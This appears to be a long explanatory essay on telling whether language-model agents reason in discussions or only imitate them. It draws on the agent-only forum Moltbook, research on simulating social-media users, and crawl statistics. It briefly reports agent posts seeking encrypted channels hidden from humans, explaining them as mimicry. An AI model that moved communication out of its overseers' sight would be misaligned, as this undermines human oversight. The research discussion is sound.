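# How to test whether language-model agents reason in a discussion or only imitate one

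## What reasoning in a discussion requires, and why fluent replies do not show it

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and sometimes memory, so that it can act without a person prompting each step. Such agents now post, reply and argue in threads, which are ordered sets of messages in which two or more participants answer one another. Their replies often read as if the writer had followed the discussion. An agent may have kept track of what the other participants claimed and responded to it, or it may only have produced text that suits the setting. Reading the replies is not enough to tell which happened, as the public dispute over Moltbook showed in early 2026.

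Moltbook is a forum that copies Reddit's layout, but where AI agents post and humans may only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026. Within days, Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called the activity there "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, saw it as the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with real-world mess, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Vijoy Pandey, a senior vice president at Cisco's Outshift, was less impressed, telling MIT Technology Review that he saw "agents pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors", a remark repeated in Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026).

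A third camp doubted that agents had written the striking posts at all. MIT Technology Review found a person posing as a bot behind the very post that Karpathy had shared, and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concluded that humans had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories about machine religions and hostility to humanity. People did not write everything, though. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, connected an agent to the site and got posts that read much like the rest. Bulk statistics have not settled the matter either. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found many of the regularities of human online communities, while Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, found that Moltbook communities differed sharply from their namesakes on Reddit. Neither result reveals whether a given reply responded to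 the message above it. (None of this put off buyers: by March Meta was acquiring the site, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026).)

Pandey's phrase does not specify a mechanism. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, offers one for the alarming posts in which agents seemed to want encrypted channels hidden from humans. On Kahn's account, an agent writes such a post because it is statistically likely text for a bot on a Reddit-like site for bots. The training text contains a good deal of science fiction about machines and many forum posts by people asking to move to private messages. Once one agent has posted the request, other agents read it and post similar ones.

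This is a plausible explanation of those posts, but it fits every fluent reply equally well. Human forums also contain many sound rebuttals and graceful concessions, so an agent that posts one of those has posted something statistically likely too. The explanation therefore doesn't help us tell which replies come from reasoning and which only imitate it.

Alexander's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, in Astral Codex Ten, suggests a better approach, which is to look for causes and effects and set aside whether the agents "really" care about anything. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. One can check whether it is more likely to post this when the project is full of bugs. One can also check whether it now leans towards drop-shipping if the owner offers it a choice the next day between a cryptocurrency site and a drop-shipping site. If both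 are true, "annoyed" is a fair summary of the agent's condition, whatever one thinks about machine feelings.

The same approach works for discussions. In the sense that can be tested, reasoning is output that depends on what claims say and how they relate to each other. It stays the same when only the wording changes, and it changes when a relevant claim changes. Surface mimicry is output that fits the form and tone of a discussion without depending on its claims in that way. Neither definition involves consciousness or sincerity, so a pretence that kept the right dependence under every variation would be reasoning. Both definitions concern what the agent would have written if the thread had been different, so no single reply, however good, can show that an agent meets either one.

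### What a model learns and what an agent sees

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or a piece of one. For example, a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and mixes in information from the earlier text, layer by layer. The numbers for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human ratings of its answers. Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate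 work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training goal can produce complicated means of meeting it. They are replying to critics, who often claim that a machine trained only to predict text can only stitch together likely strings. Their analogy is evolution, which selects for little beyond survival and reproduction, yet has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Keller and Eisenmann also cite work that traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first arrives at Texas and from there at Austin, which is more than recalling a string. This is enough to defeat the critics' argument, but it doesn't show that any particular forum reply involved reasoning. Two steps of geography are much simpler than a dispute among several parties, and the same model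 may take a shortcut wherever one is available.

A model by itself produces an answer and stops. The software around it makes it an agent, and on Moltbook that software was typically OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent reaches a thread. The agent installs a "skill", a file of written instructions, and registers an account, which the owner then verifies. As the skill instructs, it adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes it at intervals to work through a checklist. Each time it wakes, it fetches a fresh instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the interval as 30 minutes, while the version of the instructions that Willison (2026) copied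 on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* gives four hours or more. With either interval, an agent may comment because commenting is on its checklist, and it does not think about the argument between visits.

Each time the agent runs, the model receives only its context window, the text that the software passes to it for that run. This can include the standing instructions, the owner's description of the agent's character, the posts it has just fetched and any notes it kept. An earlier comment that is missing from the window cannot influence the reply. The model also doesn't learn from the thread in any lasting way. Kahn points out that the agents on Moltbook run on finished models whose internal connections no longer change. If an agent changes its position halfway through a thread, the change must come from the text in its context window or from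 chance, since models usually draw their words at random from the predicted probabilities.

Platformer describes OpenClaw as keeping a kind of memory in text files that it consults as it works, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. The two accounts can be reconciled. The files exist, but the check-in instruction that Willison quoted required the agent to store only the time of its last visit, and whether it also recorded what it had argued presumably depended on the owner's set-up. Too much memory can also cause problems. Alexander describes an agent, Eudaemon_0, that picked up the Islamic notion of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from another agent and then mentioned it everywhere. He guessed that a messaging add-on kept the idea permanently in its prompt.

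If an agent contradicts what it wrote yesterday, the first thing to check is whether yesterday's comment was in its context window. If it was missing, the agent as a whole still failed, but the cause was its memory, and a better model would not have helped. The owner's instructions can also be the cause. Goyal and colleagues treat an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the underlying model, the platform's files and the owner's prompt, so an agent that never yields may have an owner who told it not to.

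### Three abilities and a thread about late buses

In a short thread, agent A writes that the buses are late because of roadworks. Agent B replies that the roadworks ended on Tuesday and that the buses were late on Thursday. Agent C adds that nobody believes A. Later, another participant asks A again why the buses are late.

B has given evidence that supports A's claim that the buses are late but weakens A's explanation for it. Roadworks that ended on Tuesday are unlikely to delay a bus on Thursday unless some effect remained, such as a diversion that nobody cancelled. C has only applied pressure. The number of people who doubt A might matter if they had gone and looked at the street, but C gives no sign that anyone did, so C's message should not affect A's answer. When the question comes up again, A could reasonably drop the roadworks as the explanation for Thursday, keep them and point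 to a diversion, or say that it is now unsure and ask B for a source.

A needs to track claims, which means remembering who has asserted, conceded or withdrawn what. Here, A must know that the dates came from B, that C offered none, and that A's own claim is still in force because A has not taken it back. A also needs to update its stated position, meaning the answer it gives when asked, whether or not an inner belief lies behind it. An update is warranted if the new evidence or argument supports both its direction and its size. A change that comes from pressure, repetition or a wish to agree, with no new reason, is capitulation. Finally, A needs to avoid self-contradiction, which means asserting two claims that cannot both be true while both are still in force. If A says on Monday that roadworks are to blame and on Friday that it was wrong about that, it has not contradicted itself, because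 it has withdrawn the first claim.

Contradictions can be hard to identify even in a thread this small. "The roadworks caused Thursday's delay" directly contradicts "the roadworks had nothing to do with Thursday's delay". But "the roadworks ended on Tuesday" contradicts "the roadworks caused Thursday's delay" only if finished roadworks cannot cause delays, and A may have a reason to reject that premise. An evaluator who scores the second pair as a contradiction has supplied the premise themselves.

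An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. One that always answers "roadworks" is consistent, and may even recite B's objection accurately when asked, but it never updates. Another may concede to B at once, then blame the roadworks again twenty messages later without retracting the concession. It updated when the evidence arrived and can perhaps still list who said what, but it is inconsistent. A third may give up the roadworks explanation for good and then wrongly thank C for supplying the dates. It updated correctly but failed to track who said what. A single "coherence" score would not separate these agents, although their faults need different repairs. It would also overrate the first agent, because never changing position is the easiest way to be consistent.

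### Two explanations of the same reply

Suppose A answers B well, saying that it had not realised the works were over and that something else must be delaying the buses. A might have come to write this in two ways.

An associative model is a learned mapping from cues to likely responses. B's message looks like a correction because it gives specific dates and contrasts Tuesday with Thursday, and in human forums a polite concession often follows such a message. A causal model represents what produces what. Here it would contain the works, the traffic and the buses, and the fact that a cause must be present to have its effect, so removing the works would remove that cause of delay. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and aims to oneself or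 others and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. A causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behaviour, while an associative one maps cues about mental states onto the behaviour that usually accompanies them. A discussion requires knowledge of both the world and other minds, since an agent has to deal with the buses and with B and C.

On the thread as it stands, the two explanations predict the same concession. They part company when somebody changes the thread.

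One test is to reword B's correction so that it lacks the usual marks of one. B might say only that the last traffic cone left the street two days before Thursday's delays. If A works from a causal model, it should still concede, because the facts are the same. If A works from cues in the wording, it should concede less readily as the message looks less like a rebuttal. However, a model that has read an enormous number of paraphrases may have learned to give them all the same response, so a concession that survives rewording is weaker evidence of a causal model than it seems.

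Changing a fact is a stronger test. In this version, B's message keeps its wording and confident tone but says the roadworks ended on Friday instead of Tuesday. B still sounds like someone refuting A, but the roadworks were now under way on the Thursday when the buses were late, which supports A. If A has a causal model, it should hold its position and might well cite B in support. An agent that goes by how the message sounds will concede anyway. The Friday version is a matched control, a second version of a test that differs only in the feature under study.

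A calculation with invented figures shows why the control is useful. After we see a reply, the odds that A uses a causal model equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of that reply under the causal explanation divided by its probability under the associative one. In the original thread, a concession might have a probability of 0.9 under both explanations. The ratio is then 1, so even an eloquent concession leaves the odds unchanged. In the Friday version, suppose that A stands firm with probability 0.9 under the causal explanation and 0.3 under the associative one. Seeing A stand firm then triples the odds. But a merely stubborn agent would also stand firm on Friday, and a merely agreeable one would also concede on Tuesday, so we need both answers to rule out both possibilities.

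The hardest variation is an intervention that the agent is unlikely to have met in its training text. For example, a tester might privately tell C that the works started again on Wednesday night, then ask A which participants now have a reason to accept the roadworks explanation. An agent with a causal model of the participants can work out that C has one and that B has none until somebody passes the news on. An associative agent has to rely on the closest familiar pattern, perhaps that new information changes everyone's mind, or that people who objected once will object again. The second pattern gives the right answer about B by chance, so the tester should also ask what B would think after hearing the news. Interventions on the street work the same way, such as asking A whether its explanation would still hold if the bus company had moved the route to a road without works.

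The two models are the ends of a range, and one system may use both, as people do. In the persuasion experiments of Moore and colleagues, human players questioned their target closely when the task left no other way to succeed, and far less when the target was a cooperative person. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 persuaded human targets well but did no better than chance against a programmed target whose knowledge and preferences it had to find out, a pattern that Moore and colleagues attribute to an associative style. Keller and Eisenmann argue that cognitive abilities lie on a continuum, so failure on one kind of task does not prove that an ability is absent. An agent may therefore use something like a causal model to handle the dates in the bus thread and still give way to C because agents in its position usually do. An evaluator who has varied only the dates has not tested for this.

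## What a model can learn by imitating people on social media

Threads written by people on Reddit or X are convenient training material for a model that has to reply to people, because the message that prompted a reply is usually the one directly above it. Developers can therefore extract pairs of context and response without labeling anything. Most other text doesn't record what prompted it, such as an event in the writer's life or a conversation that nobody wrote down.

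To train on such a pair, the developer's program feeds the model the bus thread up to the end of B's message and looks up the next token the human replier wrote. It then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the model to make that token slightly more likely, then repeats the process for the next token. The loss doesn't depend on whether the reply was true or relevant. People answer the same message in many ways, so over a large collection of pairs the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people give each reply.

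Some replies are easy to learn under this rule. Agreement takes few words, and they hardly vary with the topic. Forum jokes often reuse a template, and the message above contains the sign that a joke is welcome, usually another joke. Outrage has familiar triggers and its own vocabulary. Self-disclosure may be the easiest, because nobody can check it. "Same thing happened to me last week" fits under almost any complaint, and a model can write it without having had the experience. In each case a reader would accept many different replies, so the model can fail to predict what a particular person wrote and still produce something that looks right. Answering B's point about the dates is harder, because fewer replies address it and the right ones depend on the dates.

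Suppose a model is about to reply to B's message about the dates of the roadworks. One possible reply is "Honestly, the buses here are a joke". In this invented example, the model gives "Honestly" a probability of 0.3, then "the buses here" 0.5, then "are a joke" 0.4, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.06. Another possible reply is "Then maybe the diversion is still up". Its three parts get 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.002. The generic complaint is 30 times more likely, although it would fit just as well if B had given different dates. Many other replies would also answer B, and together they might be quite probable, but their probability is spread over hundreds of wordings, while that of the complaints is concentrated in a few. An agent that draws its words at random from these probabilities will sometimes answer B, but one that always picks the most likely words will complain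 about the buses.

The model has made no mistake here. If people mostly grumble under such messages, an accurate imitation grumbles too.

### Whether imitation reaches the beliefs behind the words

Using the dates does lower the loss a little, and the argument in favour of imitation starts from this. Suppose that one human reply in ten depends on whether the roadworks ended on Tuesday or Friday, with the replier conceding in one case and disagreeing in the other. A model that ignores the dates gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, while a model that uses them gives the correct outcome 0.9. On those replies the second model's loss is lower by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, which averages to about 0.06 over all replies. Learning a forum's tone and vocabulary lowers the loss much more, because it helps predict nearly every word, so we should expect the model to learn tone first. With longer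 training, a larger model could also learn to use the dates.

The same applies to the people in the thread. A's next message is easier to predict if one has worked out that A blames the roadworks, distrusts the bus company and can't stand C. A may never say any of this outright, but it affects what A writes. A model that represented A's stance and beliefs would therefore predict A's messages better than one that represented only how people on the forum talk, so good imitation may require more than surface patterns.

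Two studies from 2026 bear on this argument, and at first they seem to disagree.

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that people can express the same disagreement bluntly or through sarcasm, so a model trained to reproduce a user's exact words may learn the emojis and miss the disagreement. The system, HumanLM, is a version of Qwen3-8b, a small open model. It receives a user's profile and a context, such as a news report or a thread. During training, it sometimes writes a full reply and sometimes only describes the user's state along one of six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. A second language model, the judge, compares a batch of these descriptions with what the user wrote and scores each one. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

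The separate descriptions solve a problem with scoring whole replies. One attempt may get the user's stance right and the emotion wrong, while another does the reverse, and both earn about the same score, which doesn't show the model what to fix. In testing, HumanLM writes a reasoning trace about the user's state and then the reply.

The team tested it on 216,000 responses by 26,000 users in six datasets: comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit threads about personal dilemmas, responses to political blogs, chats with AI assistants, and Enron emails. A different judge from the one in training scored how far each generated reply expressed the same states as the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2%. The strongest alternative, reinforcement learning on whole replies with a reasoning trace, averaged 10.4%, and Qwen3-8b with no extra training averaged 9.5%. Supervised fine-tuning,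 which is further training to reproduce the users' replies word for word, averaged only 6.5%. Direct imitation had thus made the model worse at this task than leaving it alone. Its replies caught the users' tone well, but they ran too long and frequently took the opposite side from the real user. (Measured dataset by dataset against the best alternative on each, HumanLM's average improvement was 16.3%.)

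In another experiment, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the most similar to their own for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% for Qwen3-8b with a reasoning trace and 27.9% for a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole replies. The paper gives two figures for the share who found HumanLM's reply at least mostly similar to their own, 55.9% in the introduction and 68.6% in the results. HumanLM's lead was smaller on naturalness, where 76.6% of participants called its replies at least "quite natural" and 72.1% said the same of Qwen3-8b's. The experiment left out the fine-tuned imitator, so the evidence that imitation gets the stance wrong comes only from the automatic judge and the team's own reading of the replies. The best system in the comparison also scored only 13.2%, which is low.

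In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used plain imitation and achieved more with it. They trained six versions of each of ten open models (1.7 to 70 billion parameters), each version on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote each set of reactions from a single belief about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive counterpart of one of these. All six sets covered the same events, and at most 1.2% of the replies contained words that named the belief.

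The test was based on Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that one core belief shapes how a person reacts to, explains, remembers and copes with events. If training on reactions teaches only their wording, answers to other kinds of question should shift in no particular direction. If it teaches a gloomy tone, answers reflecting all three negative beliefs should become more common. If it teaches the belief, answers should shift towards that belief specifically. Clinicians wrote a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The researchers took the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

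The share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% (chance) to between 31% and 41% on the five kinds of question that the training had not covered. Similar wording explained some of this rise. The shift was 39 points on the third of items where the matching reply most resembled the training text, relative to the other five replies, and 15 points on the third where its relative resemblance was weakest. None of the 576 questionnaire replies appeared word for word in the training text, and removing the items closest to it changed the estimates by at most 2.2 points in the six models examined. The effect of the trained belief also remained in nine of the ten models after a statistical control for similarity of meaning. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not reproduce the shift.

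Tone also explained some of the shift, but not all of it. When a trained model chose a reply that matched the tone of its training, such as a negative reply after negative training, it picked the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone. Training on "unlovable" reactions was an exception, because it increased the choice of "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians who checked the questionnaire also often confused these two beliefs.

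The training also changed behaviour on tasks unrelated to the reactions. Models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones, on factual questions that both could answer correctly. This suggests that the models learned more than phrases from the reactions.

Wu, Li and colleagues also measured how likely each questionnaire reply was after a neutral prompt and subtracted that from its score. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from more than 20 points to 6.1, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Most of the effect was therefore a general tendency to give certain replies, whatever the situation, which limits what the result means for discussions. The researchers also did not test long conversations or responses to contrary evidence, and they use "belief" only for a pattern of responses.

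A difference in where the model gets the belief can reconcile the two studies. In the reactions study, each training set came from a single belief, so that belief helped to predict every reply in the set and training could build it into the model permanently. Replacing some of the replies with ones written from a different belief weakened the model's preference for the target belief more than neutral replacements did. A public forum also mixes beliefs, on a much larger scale. To imitate its users, a model must infer each writer's stance from a profile or a few messages. The HumanLM results suggest that training a model to reproduce the users' words is a poor way to teach this, at least for a model with 8 billion parameters.

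The argument for imitation is therefore partly right, because predicting replies can teach a model much more than their wording. In the reactions study, however, the model learned a standing disposition, and A needs more than that to deal with B. An agent that generally doubts itself might well concede when B mentions Tuesday, but it would probably also concede if B mentioned Friday.

### Matching style, stance and the course of a discussion

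Researchers have measured how closely a model can match particular real users, and the results depend heavily on what they count as a match.

Models are best at imitating people's style. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) used politicians' posts on X and users' replies to them, in English and German, to compare a small Llama model that saw only examples in its prompt with the same model after fine-tuning. For English replies, fine-tuning raised BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.019 to 0.239. It also raised the correlation between the sentiment of generated and real replies from 0.39 to 0.59. German replies improved much less, and their BLEU rose only from 0.005 to 0.021. The researchers think the model had probably seen far less German in its original training. They recommend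 that anyone running a simulation first measure its realism in the same language and setting.

Fine-tuning on users' replies appears to succeed in Münker and colleagues' study but fail in the HumanLM comparison. The two studies used different models and data, but also different measures. A system can score well on word overlap and sentiment while arguing for the wrong side. For example, "the roadworks caused this" and "the roadworks never caused this" share almost every word, and a sentiment classifier might well rate them the same. Münker and colleagues also tested only single replies, so their figures don't show whether a simulated user would still hold its position three messages later.

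Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PsyMemBehav*, scored style and stance separately. Their data cover 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. The model gets a thread, a profile of 41 traits that another model inferred from the user's history, and five of the user's earlier actions. It must identify the message the user reacted to, predict whether the user commented, liked or reposted, and write any comment. The team first trained it on explanations that a teacher model wrote after seeing what the user did. These explanations are plausible but may not describe how the user made the decision. A second stage trained the model to prefer the more faithful of two complete attempts.

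An automatic judge gave the resulting 27-billion-parameter model 53.6 out of 100 for style, about eight points more than GPT-5.4, which had no such training. The training also raised the model's stance score from 49.4 to 68.9, but GPT-5.4 scored 69.3 without it. In a smaller version, fine-tuning on the users' actions and comments without the explanations raised the average quality of the comments from 35.6 to 39.7 but made the model slightly worse at choosing between a comment, a like and a repost. As with HumanLM, copying the output improved the text more than the decision behind it. The stance scores call for some caution because, on a sample of 150 cases, human raters gave an average of 52.3 for stance where the judge gave 56.5, a much larger gap than the one between the two leading systems.

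Stance can also be tested by asking only for an answer on a scale, which leaves the model no prose to imitate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with "digital twins", language models that each answer as a specific person. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions in its context window. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Gupta (2026) covered the work for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

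The researchers defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. With only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, the model scored 0.746, which was not statistically significantly different from the full twins' score. Correlation is a better test of whether a twin captures what sets its person apart, because it shows whether people who agree more than others have twins that also do. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 with demographics alone, so the 500 answers helped a little.

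Peng and colleagues suspect that the twins lean on demographic stereotypes. A twin may then answer as an average woman instead of an individual one, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, describes a similar distortion in simulated survey respondents, which exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In a thread, an agent with the profile of a retired bus driver might defend the bus company because people expect that of bus drivers, whatever the real driver thinks.

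Predicting when a person will change position is harder still. HugAgent, a benchmark built on interviews with 54 people, asks models to infer a person's current beliefs and predict their answers after circumstances change. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the best model inferred current beliefs with 77.6% accuracy, but no model got above 68.6% on new circumstances. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers 85.7% of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a person would change at all only 49.4% of the time, though once it had predicted a change, it usually got the direction right (88.9%). *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026) shifted simulated positions by rewriting parts of Reddit discussions, but did not compare the shifts with what real users would have done.

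Getting each participant roughly right doesn't ensure a realistic discussion either. Zhang and colleagues had several simulated users continue a real thread. They measured reciprocity, the share of interacting pairs who replied to each other. They also measured stance deviation, which adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares of comments that were for, against or neutral. The table shows these results alongside the scores for individual comments.

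| System | Style of comments | Stance of comments | Reciprocity in thread | Stance deviation of thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threads | – | – | 0.043 | 0 |
| PsyMemBehav 27B | 53.6 | 68.9 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 69.3 | 0.182 | 0.175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.6 | 62.6 | 0.313 | 0.322 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 | 65.1 | 0.375 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.7 | 59.9 | 0.444 | 0.649 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on individual comments, averaging 54.1 and 54.3 over all seven measures of comment quality. Yet the mix of opinions in GPT-5's threads ended up nearly three times as far from the real mix as in GPT-5.4's. Small errors may build up, since each simulated comment becomes part of the context for the next.

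All the systems also replied to one another too much. In the real threads, only about 4% of interacting pairs replied to each other, because most people leave a comment and move on. The training data may contribute to this, because they record what users did but not the threads they read and ignored. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found another mismatch between simulated and human conversations. People tended to discuss similar content in varied styles, while agents often converged on a style but varied in content.

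Human threads have low reciprocity, so realism is an unreliable sign of reasoning. An agent that answered every objection another agent raised would be a better participant in the discussion but a less realistic imitation of a forum user.

A simulated thread can look realistic without participants who follow the discussion. *ThreadBench* (2026) compares simulated Reddit discussions with 9,817 real ones. The baseline methods passed its tests 0% to 17% of the time, while a method called ThreadPDG passed 58% to 100%. In ThreadPDG, a planner uses a real discussion to plan a new thread and each comment in it, and a writer model then fills in the text. The program generates several candidate threads and combines the branches whose statistics look best. A comment may therefore seem to answer the one above it because the planner put it there, and a test that measures only the thread's shape would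 still pass the thread.

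## What the record of agent-only social networks shows

ThreadPDG produced realistically shaped threads without any participant having to follow the discussion. Moltbook's threads, by contrast, hardly look like conversations at all. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days (27 January to 9 March 2026). They report that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads and that only 3.3% of interactions between agents were reciprocal. They found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the comment-to-post relations they classified.

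The figures also depend on what the crawler collected, the site's instructions to agents, what text reached their context windows and how often a person stepped in, so they aren't enough to conclude that the agents weren't reasoning.

### How often agents answered one another

The post's author took no part in 474,644 (91.4%) of the 519,297 threads with at least one comment. Because this is a share of threads, an agent that started a thousand of those 474,644 threads counts a thousand times. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30% to 40% of their own threads, according to figures that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

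The true share of absent authors is probably somewhat lower than the measured share, because the crawler may have missed some authors' replies. Moltbook's interface did not return deep comment threads in full, and the team collected only 7,243 busy posts again at full depth. An author who comes back usually answers a comment, which puts the reply one level down, where the crawler had gaps.

The reciprocity figure also needs care, because the human baseline varies widely with the definition. The data contain 1,151,825 directed pairs, in which one agent commented on another, and 18,855 mutual pairs. Reciprocity is therefore 1.6%, or 3.3% if each mutual pair counts once in each direction. The paper compares this with 30% to 60% for human communities and 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, which requires no conversation. Reciprocity was only about 4% in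 Zhang and colleagues' human threads. Their measure covers single threads, where people have fewer chances to answer each other than across a whole site, so it doesn't show that Moltbook's rate is normal.

Other crawls of Moltbook disagree about reciprocity as well. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers only the first three and a half days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines ten public datasets. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses posts and their full comment trees, collected every six hours from the 100 largest communities. The table also includes Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*.

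| Study | Period (2026) | Comments | Reciprocity | Depth of threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Li | 27 January–10 February | 447,043 | 1.1% | 93.8% of comments answered the post itself |
| Dube and colleagues | 27 January–18 February | 2.8 million | – | 94.7% of comments answered the post itself |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 3.2 million | 2.9% | – |
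| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 6.7 million | 3.3% | 85.6% of commented threads had no reply to a comment |

The studies agree that threads were shallow, but their reciprocity figures range from 1.1% to 19.7%, partly because they counted differently. Holtz included replies to comments, whereas Li counted only comments on another agent's posts and had just 11.6% of the comments made in the period. Missing comments make mutual pairs look one-way. If every pair of agents had exchanged exactly one comment in each direction, true reciprocity would be 100%, but a random 11.6% sample of the comments would show reciprocity of only about 11.6%, because each comment's counterpart would have just that chance of being included. Li collected comments thread by thread and favored busy posts, so there is no simple correction, but the missing comments still lower the measured figure.

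A few accounts also write much of the content. Dube and colleagues found that 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments. In Li's data, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments, nearly all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others. Averages over all Moltbook comments therefore largely reflect a few scripted accounts. To learn about agents in general, an evaluator should compute each figure per agent before averaging.

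### What "no argumentative connection" means

Whether a comment engages with the post above it bears more directly on reasoning than whether the author comes back. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this engagement with a version of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues had trained further on arguments from public debates and social media. The classifier labels a pair of messages as inference if one supports the other, conflict if they disagree, rephrase if one restates the other, and no relation otherwise. On Moltbook, it labeled 34.18% of pairs as inference, 1.26% as rephrase, 0.01% as conflict and 64.55% as no relation.

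Suppose A posts that roadworks are delaying the buses. The reply "There were cones along the whole route" would be an inference, "the works ended on Tuesday" would be a conflict, and "so the works are to blame" would be a rephrase. "Which route do you take?" is a sensible reply but has no argumentative relation to the post. The no-relation label therefore covers questions, thanks and jokes as well as spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues take it to mean that a comment is unrelated in content to what came before, but it only means that the comment has no argumentative relation to it.

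Other numbers in their study suggest that many comments did fit the post. For a separate analysis of harmful content, they sorted posts and comments into nine topics. For the average author, 53.1% of comments had the same topic as the post above them. Given the overall shares of the topics, comments placed at random would have matched only about 18% of the time. The paper also cites the low overlap in vocabulary between comments and posts (3.2% in one place, 0.69% in another), but this measure divides the shared words by all the distinct words in both texts, so a comment of 20 distinct words, all taken from a post with 200, would score only 10%.

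The comments often suited the topic without supporting or disputing anything. Imitation of a forum would probably produce this pattern, because generic replies are easy to write, but so would small talk between people who can reason.

The figure for conflict is hard to believe, and the classifier probably misses much of the disagreement in agents' writing. Feng and colleagues used a language model to flag comments that were openly antagonistic towards another agent. Even under posts that contained no antagonism, it flagged 3.6% of comments. Antagonism is not the same as disagreement, but for both figures to be right, agents would have to be openly antagonistic hundreds of times as often as they disagreed. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well a classifier trained on human debate handles agent text, and they report no accuracy for theirs on Moltbook.

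Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared about 319,000 relations between a post and its first comment with about 320,000 between a comment and its reply. Unrelated responses and rephrasings were both more common further down the thread. They conclude that conversations stall as agents repeat earlier content.

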